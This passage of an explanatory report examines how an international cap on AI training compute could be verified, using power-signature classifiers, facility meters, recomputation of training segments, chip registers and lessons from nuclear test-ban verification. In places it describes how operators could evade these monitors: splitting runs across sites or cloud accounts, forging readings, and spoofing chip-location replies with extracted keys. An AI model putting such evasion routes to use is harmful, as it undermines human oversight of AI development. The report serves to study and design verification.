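Mistakes in the original recordings can also disable the method. Some recordings train the software to recognize permitted work, and others set the alert threshold. When both sets covered only answer-writing, the alarm was on almost continuously while the chip idled, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Kimpson then added idling to the second set only. The software still treated idling as unusual, so the threshold rose to a level where idling no longer triggered alerts. The monitor then raised no false alerts,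 but it missed all 188 training episodes.

A monitor that never raises an alert may be broken, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training runs that resemble permitted work as closely as a hidden run would. Inspectors should also watch the original recordings being made and spread them over several days. When the software had recordings from only one session, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

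### One meter for a whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one and searched its readings for the rhythm of training, which can speed up or slow down during a run. Their software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second stretches and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out in each stretch. It then finds the path through these frequencies with the highest value of

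score = average strength along the path − average penalty for changes in frequency

and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A real training run gives a strong line that drifts slowly, so it scores well. Random peaks in inference tend to jump between frequencies and lose points.

The method needs only a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Even a 1% false positive rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alerts a day at one site, so the researchers combined each day's recordings and set a 0.1% daily false positive rate. At that rate, fifty sites would produce about 18 false alerts a year.

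These figures depend on how closely the simulated data resemble a real data centre. Measurements from whole facilities are mostly proprietary, and the researchers had to design the inference part of the simulation themselves. Permitted work can also have a regular rhythm, for example when servers process a large batch of documents or run a repetitive scientific program. If such work continued for days, combining the recordings would only strengthen the false alert. A verifier could list the known harmless rhythms at each site, but would need access to the equipment to do so.

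The rhythm can also disappear for innocent reasons. Grid operators may want data centres to smooth their power use with batteries, which could hide the training cycle from a meter at the building's edge. The meter would then have to be installed between the batteries and the chips.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Classifiers infer from outside what a chip is doing, while recomputation directly tests the operator's account of a job. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by having chips log traces of their activity for later analysis. Baker and colleagues also credit Shavit, along with earlier work on "proof of learning", with the idea of rerunning random segments of training to check whether they reproduce the declared results.

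*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking the integrity of a training run, shows how this works in detail:

1. Commit to a record. During training, the operator regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data it used between one save and the next. It gives the verifier hashes of these records, so that it cannot alter them later without being caught.
2. Sample. Only after receiving the hashes does the verifier choose some segments of the run at random.
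3. Rerun. The verifier loads the weights saved at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training steps with the same data.
4. Compare. The verifier measures how far the new result is from the recorded one and accepts the run if every difference is within a tolerance.

The difference is

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖

where *w* is the set of weights at the start of the segment, *w*′ the set that the operator recorded at the end, and *ŵ* the set that the rerun produced. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the rerun moves the weights a distance of 10 and finishes 0.1 away from the operator's record, *e* is 1%.

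The verifier can save computing by rerunning only a random sample of the declared work. In the earlier accounting example, a forbidden run took up 3.2% of the work at a large site. If the operator had declared it as something else, 71 random samples of equal size would have a 90% chance of including part of it. This assumes that rerunning a falsely declared job always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records that pass, and the verifier would need further tests to catch this.

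Recomputation also covers only the jobs that the operator declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a cluster. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The device would not need to store the data, but rerunning a job would still expose its weights and data to the computers that reran it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate cluster for the reruns. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, and the operator would control what information left the building.

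### Why honest reruns can fail

Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips perform many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the timing. *TAO* (2025), which describes a scheme for verifying neural-network computations, lists such effects as reasons why two honest runs can differ.

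The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, and its size determines the false positive rate. *SciCheck* has verifiers repeat segments of a run of their own, take the largest difference they find and multiply it by a safety margin. The margin is essential because an honest operator could easily fail without it. Suppose a verifier measures 100 honest segments, sets the tolerance at the largest difference among them, and then tests 71 honest segments from an operator. If all 171 are comparable, each is equally likely to have the largest difference, so the chance that one of the operator's segments has it and fails the test is 71 in 171, or about 42%.

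A larger margin prevents most of these false positives but also lets larger changes to the record pass. Even with a larger margin, an honest operator could fail the check if its chips round differently from the chips the verifier used to set the tolerance. Rerunning a failed segment on the operator's type of chip before raising an alert would help the verifier rule this out.

Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance, because rounding errors accumulate as a rerun gets longer. But they require the operator to hash its records more often, which slows training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured this trade-off and found that errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, were too large for inference to be verified reliably. A 32-bit format reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it takes more memory and time, so few operators would want to use it for all their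 work.

*TAO* sets a separate acceptance range for each type of operation and can trace a dispute to a single operation. Narrow ranges leave less room for cheating, but a long job gives an honest operator many chances to fail a check. If one honestly run operation in 100,000 fell outside its range, a rerun with a million operations would produce about ten false positives. Setting the tolerance for the whole audit, rather than for each comparison alone, avoids this problem.

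### What the main verification designs consider feasible

Three reports combine these methods into complete designs. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if it worked fully, could verify compliance without the others.

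*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing simple verification devices in data centres and building one data centre that all parties have inspected and can trust with secret data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rely more on physical access, which they think can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

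| Design | Feasible at once or soon | Needs new equipment or research |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, though their effectiveness is unclear | Traffic recorders and sensors that could be added to existing chips; secure chips, which might mean replacing millions |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share knowledge or pool resources | Any regulation of what data centres compute, which could take up to five years of serious effort |
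| Scher and Thiergart | Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Trusted computers for reruns; secure processors beside each chip, which might take less than two years to design and test |

The designs differ partly because they start from different assumptions. The Oxford report deliberately assumes that algorithms will improve quickly and that training across many sites will be nearly as efficient as training at one. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want the agreement and will accept intrusive inspections. None of the three considers technical monitoring of chips' computations ready for use against a determined state.

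Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to classify workloads from outside signals such as power use, but thought it might work if inspectors could temporarily see an operator's code to get correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's experiment supports this, though only for one chip running a small model. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, and an operator serving many models would have far more kinds of permitted work to record.

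### Beginning with public clusters

Better data on permitted work would help all these methods. A 2026 proposal would begin with publicly funded clusters, which would publish the readings their chips already produce, with labels stating what each chip was doing. AI companies probably would not share such labels, and independent researchers have too few chips. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, could be the first cluster to do this. Researchers use it to train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public.

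A voluntary programme could not verify an agreement, because operators can forge their readings and those who volunteered would be the ones nobody was worried about. Governments might also treat voluntary participation as a substitute for inspection.

A public cluster would be most useful for measuring false positives. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alert per 1,000 chip-hours, researchers need about 3,000 chip-hours of permitted work without an alert. Ten thousand chips produce that in 18 minutes. Since chips running the same job may trigger false alerts together, researchers would also need data from many different jobs and days, which the cluster could provide.

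### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training steps make the high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the computing can go into generating answers, which is the same operation as serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. The four classification studies did not test reinforcement learning.

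If generating answers takes 90% of the computing in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a classifier that correctly recognised every training step would count only 10²⁴ FLOP and miss the violation. An agreement would therefore have to count the generation as part of the run. Rerunning a sample could confirm that a model generated certain answers, but not what happened to them afterwards. The operator would have to log where the answers went, and a verifier could check whether they appeared in the data for a later training step.

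Network traffic may also help distinguish training from inference. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers need new weights after each round of updates, whereas a model serving customers can keep the same weights for weeks. Weights for a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes in a 16-bit format. Frequent transfers of that size to a supposed inference cluster would call for an explanation.

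Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, presents the opposite problem. It has the same rhythm and weight updates as a large run, so a detector may correctly recognise it as training even though the agreement permits it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/16,000 of the assumed limit.

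Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter would also detect permitted fine-tuning and could not measure how large it was. A verifier would have to combine the meter's alert with the operator's declaration and an estimate of the total computing used. The agreement would also have to specify whether fine-tuning counts toward the original run's total. Otherwise an operator could stop a run just below the limit and continue it as fine-tuning.

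### Training spread over many sites

Sites that each stay below the limit can exceed it together, as with the small clusters that MIRI's rules address. A power meter might detect training at each site, but each run would look lawful if the agreement permits small runs. Scher and Thiergart rate the number of chips a job uses as a signal that is unlikely to work between states, because a government that controls all the chips can divide a large job into small ones.

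The sites have to exchange results, so Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for training. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second, the group would need to send only about 4 megabits a second.

A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Sending it every second would need 1.6 million megabits a second, about 400,000 times as much as the text. But some training methods let sites work separately for longer between exchanges. Sites that exchanged updates once an hour would need about 440 megabits a second, about 100 times as much as the text. A limit of 10 megabits a second would stretch each exchange to 44 hours. Compressing the updates would shorten this,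 and lawful services that handle images or video would need a higher limit. The gap between permitted and forbidden traffic could therefore become narrow.

Recomputation could help show which sites are training the same model. Sites that cooperate must repeatedly bring their weights into agreement, while separate runs that start from random weights produce unrelated models. A verifier with records from all the declared sites could therefore compare the saved weights and add up the computing for each model instead of each site. This would not cover undeclared sites, which have to be detected by tracking the chips themselves.

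### Algorithms that need less computing

If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, well below the assumed limit. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely, and that verification should focus on the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against those that follow.

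Some new algorithms could also remove the signals that detectors look for, even if their designers weren't trying to hide anything. The building-level meter detects training only when the chips are synchronized. If an algorithm let each chip continue without waiting for the others, there would be no shared pattern of activity to detect.

The parties could lower the legal limit to keep pace, but smaller runs are harder to find. In the earlier accounting test with a 3% measurement error, the chance of catching a hidden run would fall from 28% to about 7% for a run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The test would have a 5% chance of raising an alert even if the operator had hidden nothing.

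## Moving from an unexplained alert to a finding of violation

If an accounting test raises an alert 5% of the time when nobody has hidden anything, an alert cannot prove that an operator trained a forbidden model. Somebody has to ask for an explanation, seek access if the explanation is unconvincing, and then judge whether the state broke the agreement. The test-ban treaty and IAEA safeguards assign these tasks differently.

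### Who decides, and how long it takes

The CTBTO supplies data, and its member states judge what an event was. The treaty does not even provide for calculating an explosion's yield, as Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out. Nor can the organization's staff start an inspection. A state has to request one, using the network's data, its own intelligence or both. Article IV of the treaty sets short deadlines for what follows:

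| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A state answers another's request for clarification | 48 hours |
| The Executive Council votes on a request for an inspection | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension |

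At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 km² that is no more than 50 km across. Afterwards the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and can suspend that right. These procedures become available only when the treaty enters into force.

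The IAEA's own staff start the process. Inspectors who find a discrepancy ask the operator and the state to explain it, and may take new measurements. If that doesn't resolve the discrepancy, the director general can request a special inspection, which goes beyond the places and records covered by routine inspections. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that lets inspectors visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. The director general reports unresolved cases to the Board of Governors, whose member states decide whether to make a finding.

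No deadline covers the whole process. The agency requested a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear facilities in Iran in August 2002, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. North Korea's refusal gave the Board a simple fact to judge. Iran let inspectors in and kept offering explanations that they had to check, while European governments tried to negotiate a settlement.

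### The accusation about 22 June 2020

The United States had voiced suspicions about China's Lop Nur test site since 2019 without concluding that China had broken the test ban. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock.

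The CTBTO's head responded the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he wrote that the network had found nothing on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. He added that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement as full proof that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, who had helped find China's missile silos, reviewed public seismic data and saw no sign of an explosion near the site.

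On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In a speech later that month he called it "a probable explosion", according to the Star Tribune.

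Also on 17 February, CTBTO (2026) announced that its network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone were not enough to identify their cause with confidence.

Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The signal had strong P-waves compared with its S-waves, as an explosion's would. But natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them.

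Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. This does not rule out a test, because China could have used another part of the site, or set off a small explosion in an existing tunnel without leaving signs visible from above.

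### How both CTBTO statements can be true

The network can detect events that are much too small for it to identify. Floyd's first statement, that nothing that day had the recognisable features of a nuclear test, was about identification, and the second was about detection. An event also needs detections from three primary seismic stations to enter the IDC's reviewed bulletin, and NORSAR said that only a station in Kazakhstan had detected these two events. The bulletin therefore would not have listed them, and at magnitude 2.75 they would have been too small for the screening program to test.

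The first statement was still easy to misread. In ordinary English, an event of unknown cause is "consistent with" an explosion, because it could have been one. China treated the statement as proof of innocence, but a network with a 500-tonne detection limit could not rule out a smaller test. Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO took 11 days to mention the two events.

A compute verifier could avoid this misunderstanding by stating its detection limit with every result. In the earlier accounting example, "no violation detected" would be misleading for a site with 100,000 chips, because the test misses a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP 72% of the time. The verifier could instead say that it would probably have detected a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out a smaller one.

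### What the signal leaves open

To prove the accusation, the United States would have to show that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear and that it happened at a Chinese test site. The analyst Christopher Wright, quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), says the published seismic information establishes none of these. In his view, a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the same shaking.

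The location is uncertain because analysts have to estimate it from one station's data, using the direction of the waves and the delay between them. At a distance of 720 km, an error of 5° in the direction shifts the estimated location by about 60 km. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, and Osugi places both well over 100 km from the test site. Natural earthquakes also happen in the area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) reports that the waves from a much larger event close to the site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

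Estimates of the size depend on whether China muffled the blast. NORSAR's analysis gives 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT without muffling, and Yeaw's figure was 10 tonnes, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that found that a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An apparent yield of 10 tonnes would then mean a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. This calculation shows that the American account is possible but isn't evidence for it, because any small tremor could be interpreted as a large test under the same assumption.

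The most detailed later assessment, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026) from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, leans towards the American view but calls the evidence inconclusive. It argues that the second signal could be the cavity collapsing after the explosion, and that the pattern fits neither an earthquake nor typical mining. NORSAR's seismologists were less definite about the pattern and thought an earthquake remained possible. A collapse would also have to happen at the site of the explosion, so the theory requires the CTBTO's two location estimates to be wrong by tens of kilometres, which is possible with only one station.

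### Thirty more candidates

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who has worked on the IDC's methods, searched the network's recordings again with a more sensitive technique. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the software compares new signals with recordings of earlier events, called templates. A match can reveal a signal too weak to stand out from the noise by its strength alone. The search used 76 earlier events as templates. It covered three days because news reports had not made clear which time zone the date referred to.

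It produced 30 candidates in a region about the size of Ukraine: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. The reviewed bulletin lists one event there in the same period, an earthquake-sized signal more than an hour after the alleged test. No analyst has reviewed the 30 candidates, and Kitov does not connect any of them with the signals at 09:18. Twenty of the candidates occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work.

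At that rate, any hour in this part of the day had about an even chance of containing a candidate. A match in time with an alleged test would therefore mean little unless the location and the shape of the waves also fitted. The templates came from bulletin entries since 2003, so they apparently did not include China's tests, which ended in 1996. Recordings of those tests would be better templates, and a 2020 report by two Livermore researchers, which Liang cites, suggests that they might let the network detect new explosions of a few tonnes at the same site.

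Better data may already exist. The geophysicist Paul Richards told *Science* that China's earthquake agency must have records from stations much closer to the event, and he urged China to release the relevant data.

### Why nobody could inspect the site

Stations were meant to be only one part of the treaty's verification system. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that consultation, confidence-building measures and on-site inspection exist to deal with disputes over events below the network's detection limit. But neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so both the accuser and the accused had helped to keep these procedures unavailable.

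Inspectors would have had difficulty even with the treaty in force. The CTBTO's two locations are too far apart to fit into one inspection area. By the time of the accusation, more than five years had passed, so any aftershocks would have stopped. Argon-37, a radioactive gas that inspectors look for after an underground nuclear explosion, has a half-life of 35 days and would have decayed away. Inspectors could still have searched for a cavity with instruments that measure gravity or electrical resistance, and drilled for longer-lived radioactive material. If they had found a cavity but no such material, its purpose would have remained in doubt, as happened with the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

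Governments could arrange visits without the treaty. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. The CTBTO is practising for when it is allowed to inspect. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

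The allegation has had consequences even though no international body has made a finding on it. In August, Yeaw said that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume nuclear testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

### The suspected Russian test of 1997

Recordings from several stations discredited an earlier accusation. On 16 August 1997, instruments detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.6 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion. American officials questioned Russia, which denied the accusation and demanded an apology.

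The suspicion had some basis, because Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month. Russia said these were subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but cause no self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits such tests. Knowing about the experiments made it easier to interpret a nearby tremor as a forbidden test.

The location was the first strong evidence against a test. Ringdal (1997) reports that NORSAR quickly placed the event in the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. The estimated error was about 10 km, although Ringdal was unsure how close that was to the actual error. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, an October 1997 *Washington Post* article, reports that the CIA's original location was wrong. It adds that the agency searched its sources for two months and found no unusual radioactivity, underwater blast sounds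 or signs of drilling at sea.

Other evidence pointed to an earthquake. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* reports that a very small aftershock followed at the same place several hours later. The ratio of P-waves to S-waves also matched earthquakes in the region and differed clearly from past nuclear tests. The CTBTO's member states have kept this ratio out of automatic screening, but here specialists could weigh it together with the location and the aftershock.

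The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). On 4 November an outside panel concluded that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the activity at the test site. The CIA's statement on the panel's work added that seismic data could not show with certainty whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. The Arms Control Association criticised this caution for making the monitoring network look weaker than it was. The panel could leave that question open because neither an earthquake nor a chemical explosion would have broken the treaty.

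When its newsletter published *Anatomy of a False Alarm* (1997), the geologist Lynn Sykes's review of the case, the Federation of American Scientists complained that corrections never get as much press attention as the first alarm. It added in the introduction that as instruments detect smaller earthquakes, people will sometimes mistake those near test sites for explosions. A compute verifier with more sensitive meters would likewise find more harmless anomalies at the sites it already suspected.

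### Should a state or a measurement start an inspection?

An agreement on compute could follow the test ban and let only states request inspections, or it could make an inspection automatic when a measurement crosses an agreed limit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes automatic inspections. The article, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Under its proposal, a new organisation would monitor computing continuously and inspect sites after anomalies, after requests from states, and routinely at the most important facilities.

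Their main argument for automatic triggers is that states often do not accuse one another. They write that states do not use their right to demand a challenge inspection of another state when the violator has a great power as its patron. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have this right, but none used it in the convention's first 25 years. Fear of a powerful patron is only one possible reason, since states could also ask questions privately or send experts by agreement. A government may also stay silent to protect a secret source. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had evidence about Lop Nur beyond the seismic data.

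An automatic trigger also makes an inspection less of an insult. If the organisation visited 50 large sites at random each year and ten more after alerts, outsiders could not infer from a visit that anyone suspected the operator. An automatic trigger saves time too, because most of a 90-day training run could pass while a government spent two months deciding whether to make an accusation. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a prohibited run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

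The case for letting states decide whether to inspect is strongest where false positives are common. The IDC's screening program tests about 14 events a day without clearing them, and nobody could inspect 14 sites a day. A trigger set at 500 tonnes would make the number manageable, but it would have excluded the Lop Nur signals. A state with other intelligence has to decide whether events that small justify an inspection.

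Declared computing sites are more suitable for automatic triggers. In the earlier accounting example, quarterly tests at 50 sites produced about ten false positives a year, and inspectors could visit ten sites. Each visit would still risk revealing how fast a country can assemble computing power or which sites serve its armed forces. An undeclared site has no meter to set off the trigger, so inspections there would still depend on someone's suspicion.

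How sure a verifier should be before acting depends on what a mistake costs. If acting against a violator brings a benefit *B* and acting against an innocent state costs *F*, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of a violation exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *B*)

Suppose that visiting an innocent site does a tenth as much harm as catching a violation does good. A visit is then justified if the probability of a violation is above 9%. If a false public accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the accuser should be at least 80% sure. In the earlier example with 10,000 site-months, only 5% of first-stage alerts were real, too few to justify a visit. Of the alerts that passed an independent review, about 83% were real, which would easily justify a visit but barely justify an accusation. If the two stages tended to make the same mistakes, an accusation would not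 be justified.

An automatic trigger therefore works best after a review, and it should start an inspection without implying a violation. Daley describes a similar arrangement between the United States and China, in which a jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with other evidence and requests limited access when the two don't match. As in the IAEA's procedure, no government has to make the first accusation. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. But the secretariat's staff would have to use judgement, and a government that wanted to block an inspection could pressure them. A fixed trigger is harder to influence, but operators can plan around it more easily.

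The agreement must also define a violation precisely enough for evidence to show whether one occurred. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the test-ban treaty lacks an agreed definition of a nuclear test, but Liang reports that the negotiators all understood the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. An agreement on AI compute would have the same problem if its parties disagreed about whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts as training, and no inspection could resolve that disagreement.

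### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted some inspections in principle. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

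Daley argues that neither number came from seismology. Each expressed how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, given that inspections offered opportunities for spying as well as reassurance. A calculation with an assumed number of events shows why science could not choose between them. Suppose that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and that inspectors chose among them at random:

| Secret tests in the year | Chance of inspecting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
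|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |

Seven inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have missed a single secret test nine times out of ten, and a 90% chance of catching it would have required 63. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A government that feared any secret test at all would not have been satisfied with seven inspections, though one that thought a single test hardly mattered could have accepted three.

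Negotiators over compute would face the same choice: accept a 28% chance of catching a hidden run, or demand 95% and the intrusive metering it requires. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to cite every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified, as opponents of the test ban did with decoupling. He recommends that governments, laboratories and chip makers test monitoring methods together before positions harden. An international group of seismologists did this for two decades before the 1996 treaty, and Daley thinks work on AI would have to go much faster.

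## Building a screening system for declared and undeclared compute

Governments, laboratories and chip makers can test monitoring methods together only if they know how the methods would fit into one system. The earlier examples assumed a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a register of large clusters. A system to verify that agreement could have seven steps, each with a choice for the parties to make and its own signs of failure:

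| Step | Choice for the parties | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips and sites | The smallest site that must register | Inspectors find chips whose serial numbers are not in the register |
| Declare the work | How often operators report, and in how much detail | Declared chip-hours do not add up to the site's capacity |
| Compare declarations with measurements | The alert threshold | The share of flagged sites drifts, or staged violations raise no alert |
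| Combine signals | Which signals count as independent evidence | Different instruments keep flagging the same lawful work |
| Review by analysts | What evidence analysts see, and when they may close a case | Two analysts reach different answers on the same case |
| Question the operator | The deadline and the proof required | Operators repeat an explanation without records to support it |
| Inspect the site | Who can order a visit, and what inspectors may open | Inspectors arrive too late or leave with the question unanswered |

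### Registering the chips

The register matters most because an unregistered chip produces no measurements for the later steps to examine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because many small data centres can train one model together.

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the parts and machines needed to produce them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A verifier could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow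 the chip to a registered site. It could also compare the number of chips a factory reports making with the amount of memory it buys. If each chip needs eight memory stacks, and a factory bought 8.8 million stacks but reported a million chips, its operator would have to explain what happened to the memory for another 100,000 chips.

Chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out about 310 forbidden runs at once, each using 3,200 chips for 90 days. Inspectors would also still need to locate the chips whose owners are known.

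Once every new chip goes to a registered site, the hidden stock can only shrink, but it would shrink slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 590,000 of the million would still work after five years.

Inspectors could start counting existing chips immediately if operators let them in. Later, chips could report their location by sending signed replies to messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the question must come from within 500 km of the server. This method shows roughly where a chip is without revealing the building, which would suit a government with military sites. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could make another machine answer in its place.

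The lower the legal limit, the more the screening system depends on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 chips and 320 MW, and satellites could easily find a single site of that size. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 320 chips and about 0.3 MW, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

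### Following leads to unregistered sites

Undeclared sites send no weekly reports, so the verifier needs a separate list of leads. Electricity records could help if a state shared them, because computing clusters draw steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both numbers are probably higher now. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so steady use alone is a weak lead. The lead is much stronger if a building draws a steady 3 MW and its owner has bought more chips than it has registered.

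A violator could also rent chips from a lawful data centre, possibly in another country. To catch this, cloud providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at a set fraction of the limit, an idea that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Egan and Heim. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on the assumed hardware, so a warning at half the limit would come at about 3.5 million. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing the work among several accounts or providers, unless the verifier could connect them.

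Even all these methods together might not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. A verifier should therefore report the smallest hidden site its search would probably have found, just as it would report a meter's detection limit.

### What operators would declare

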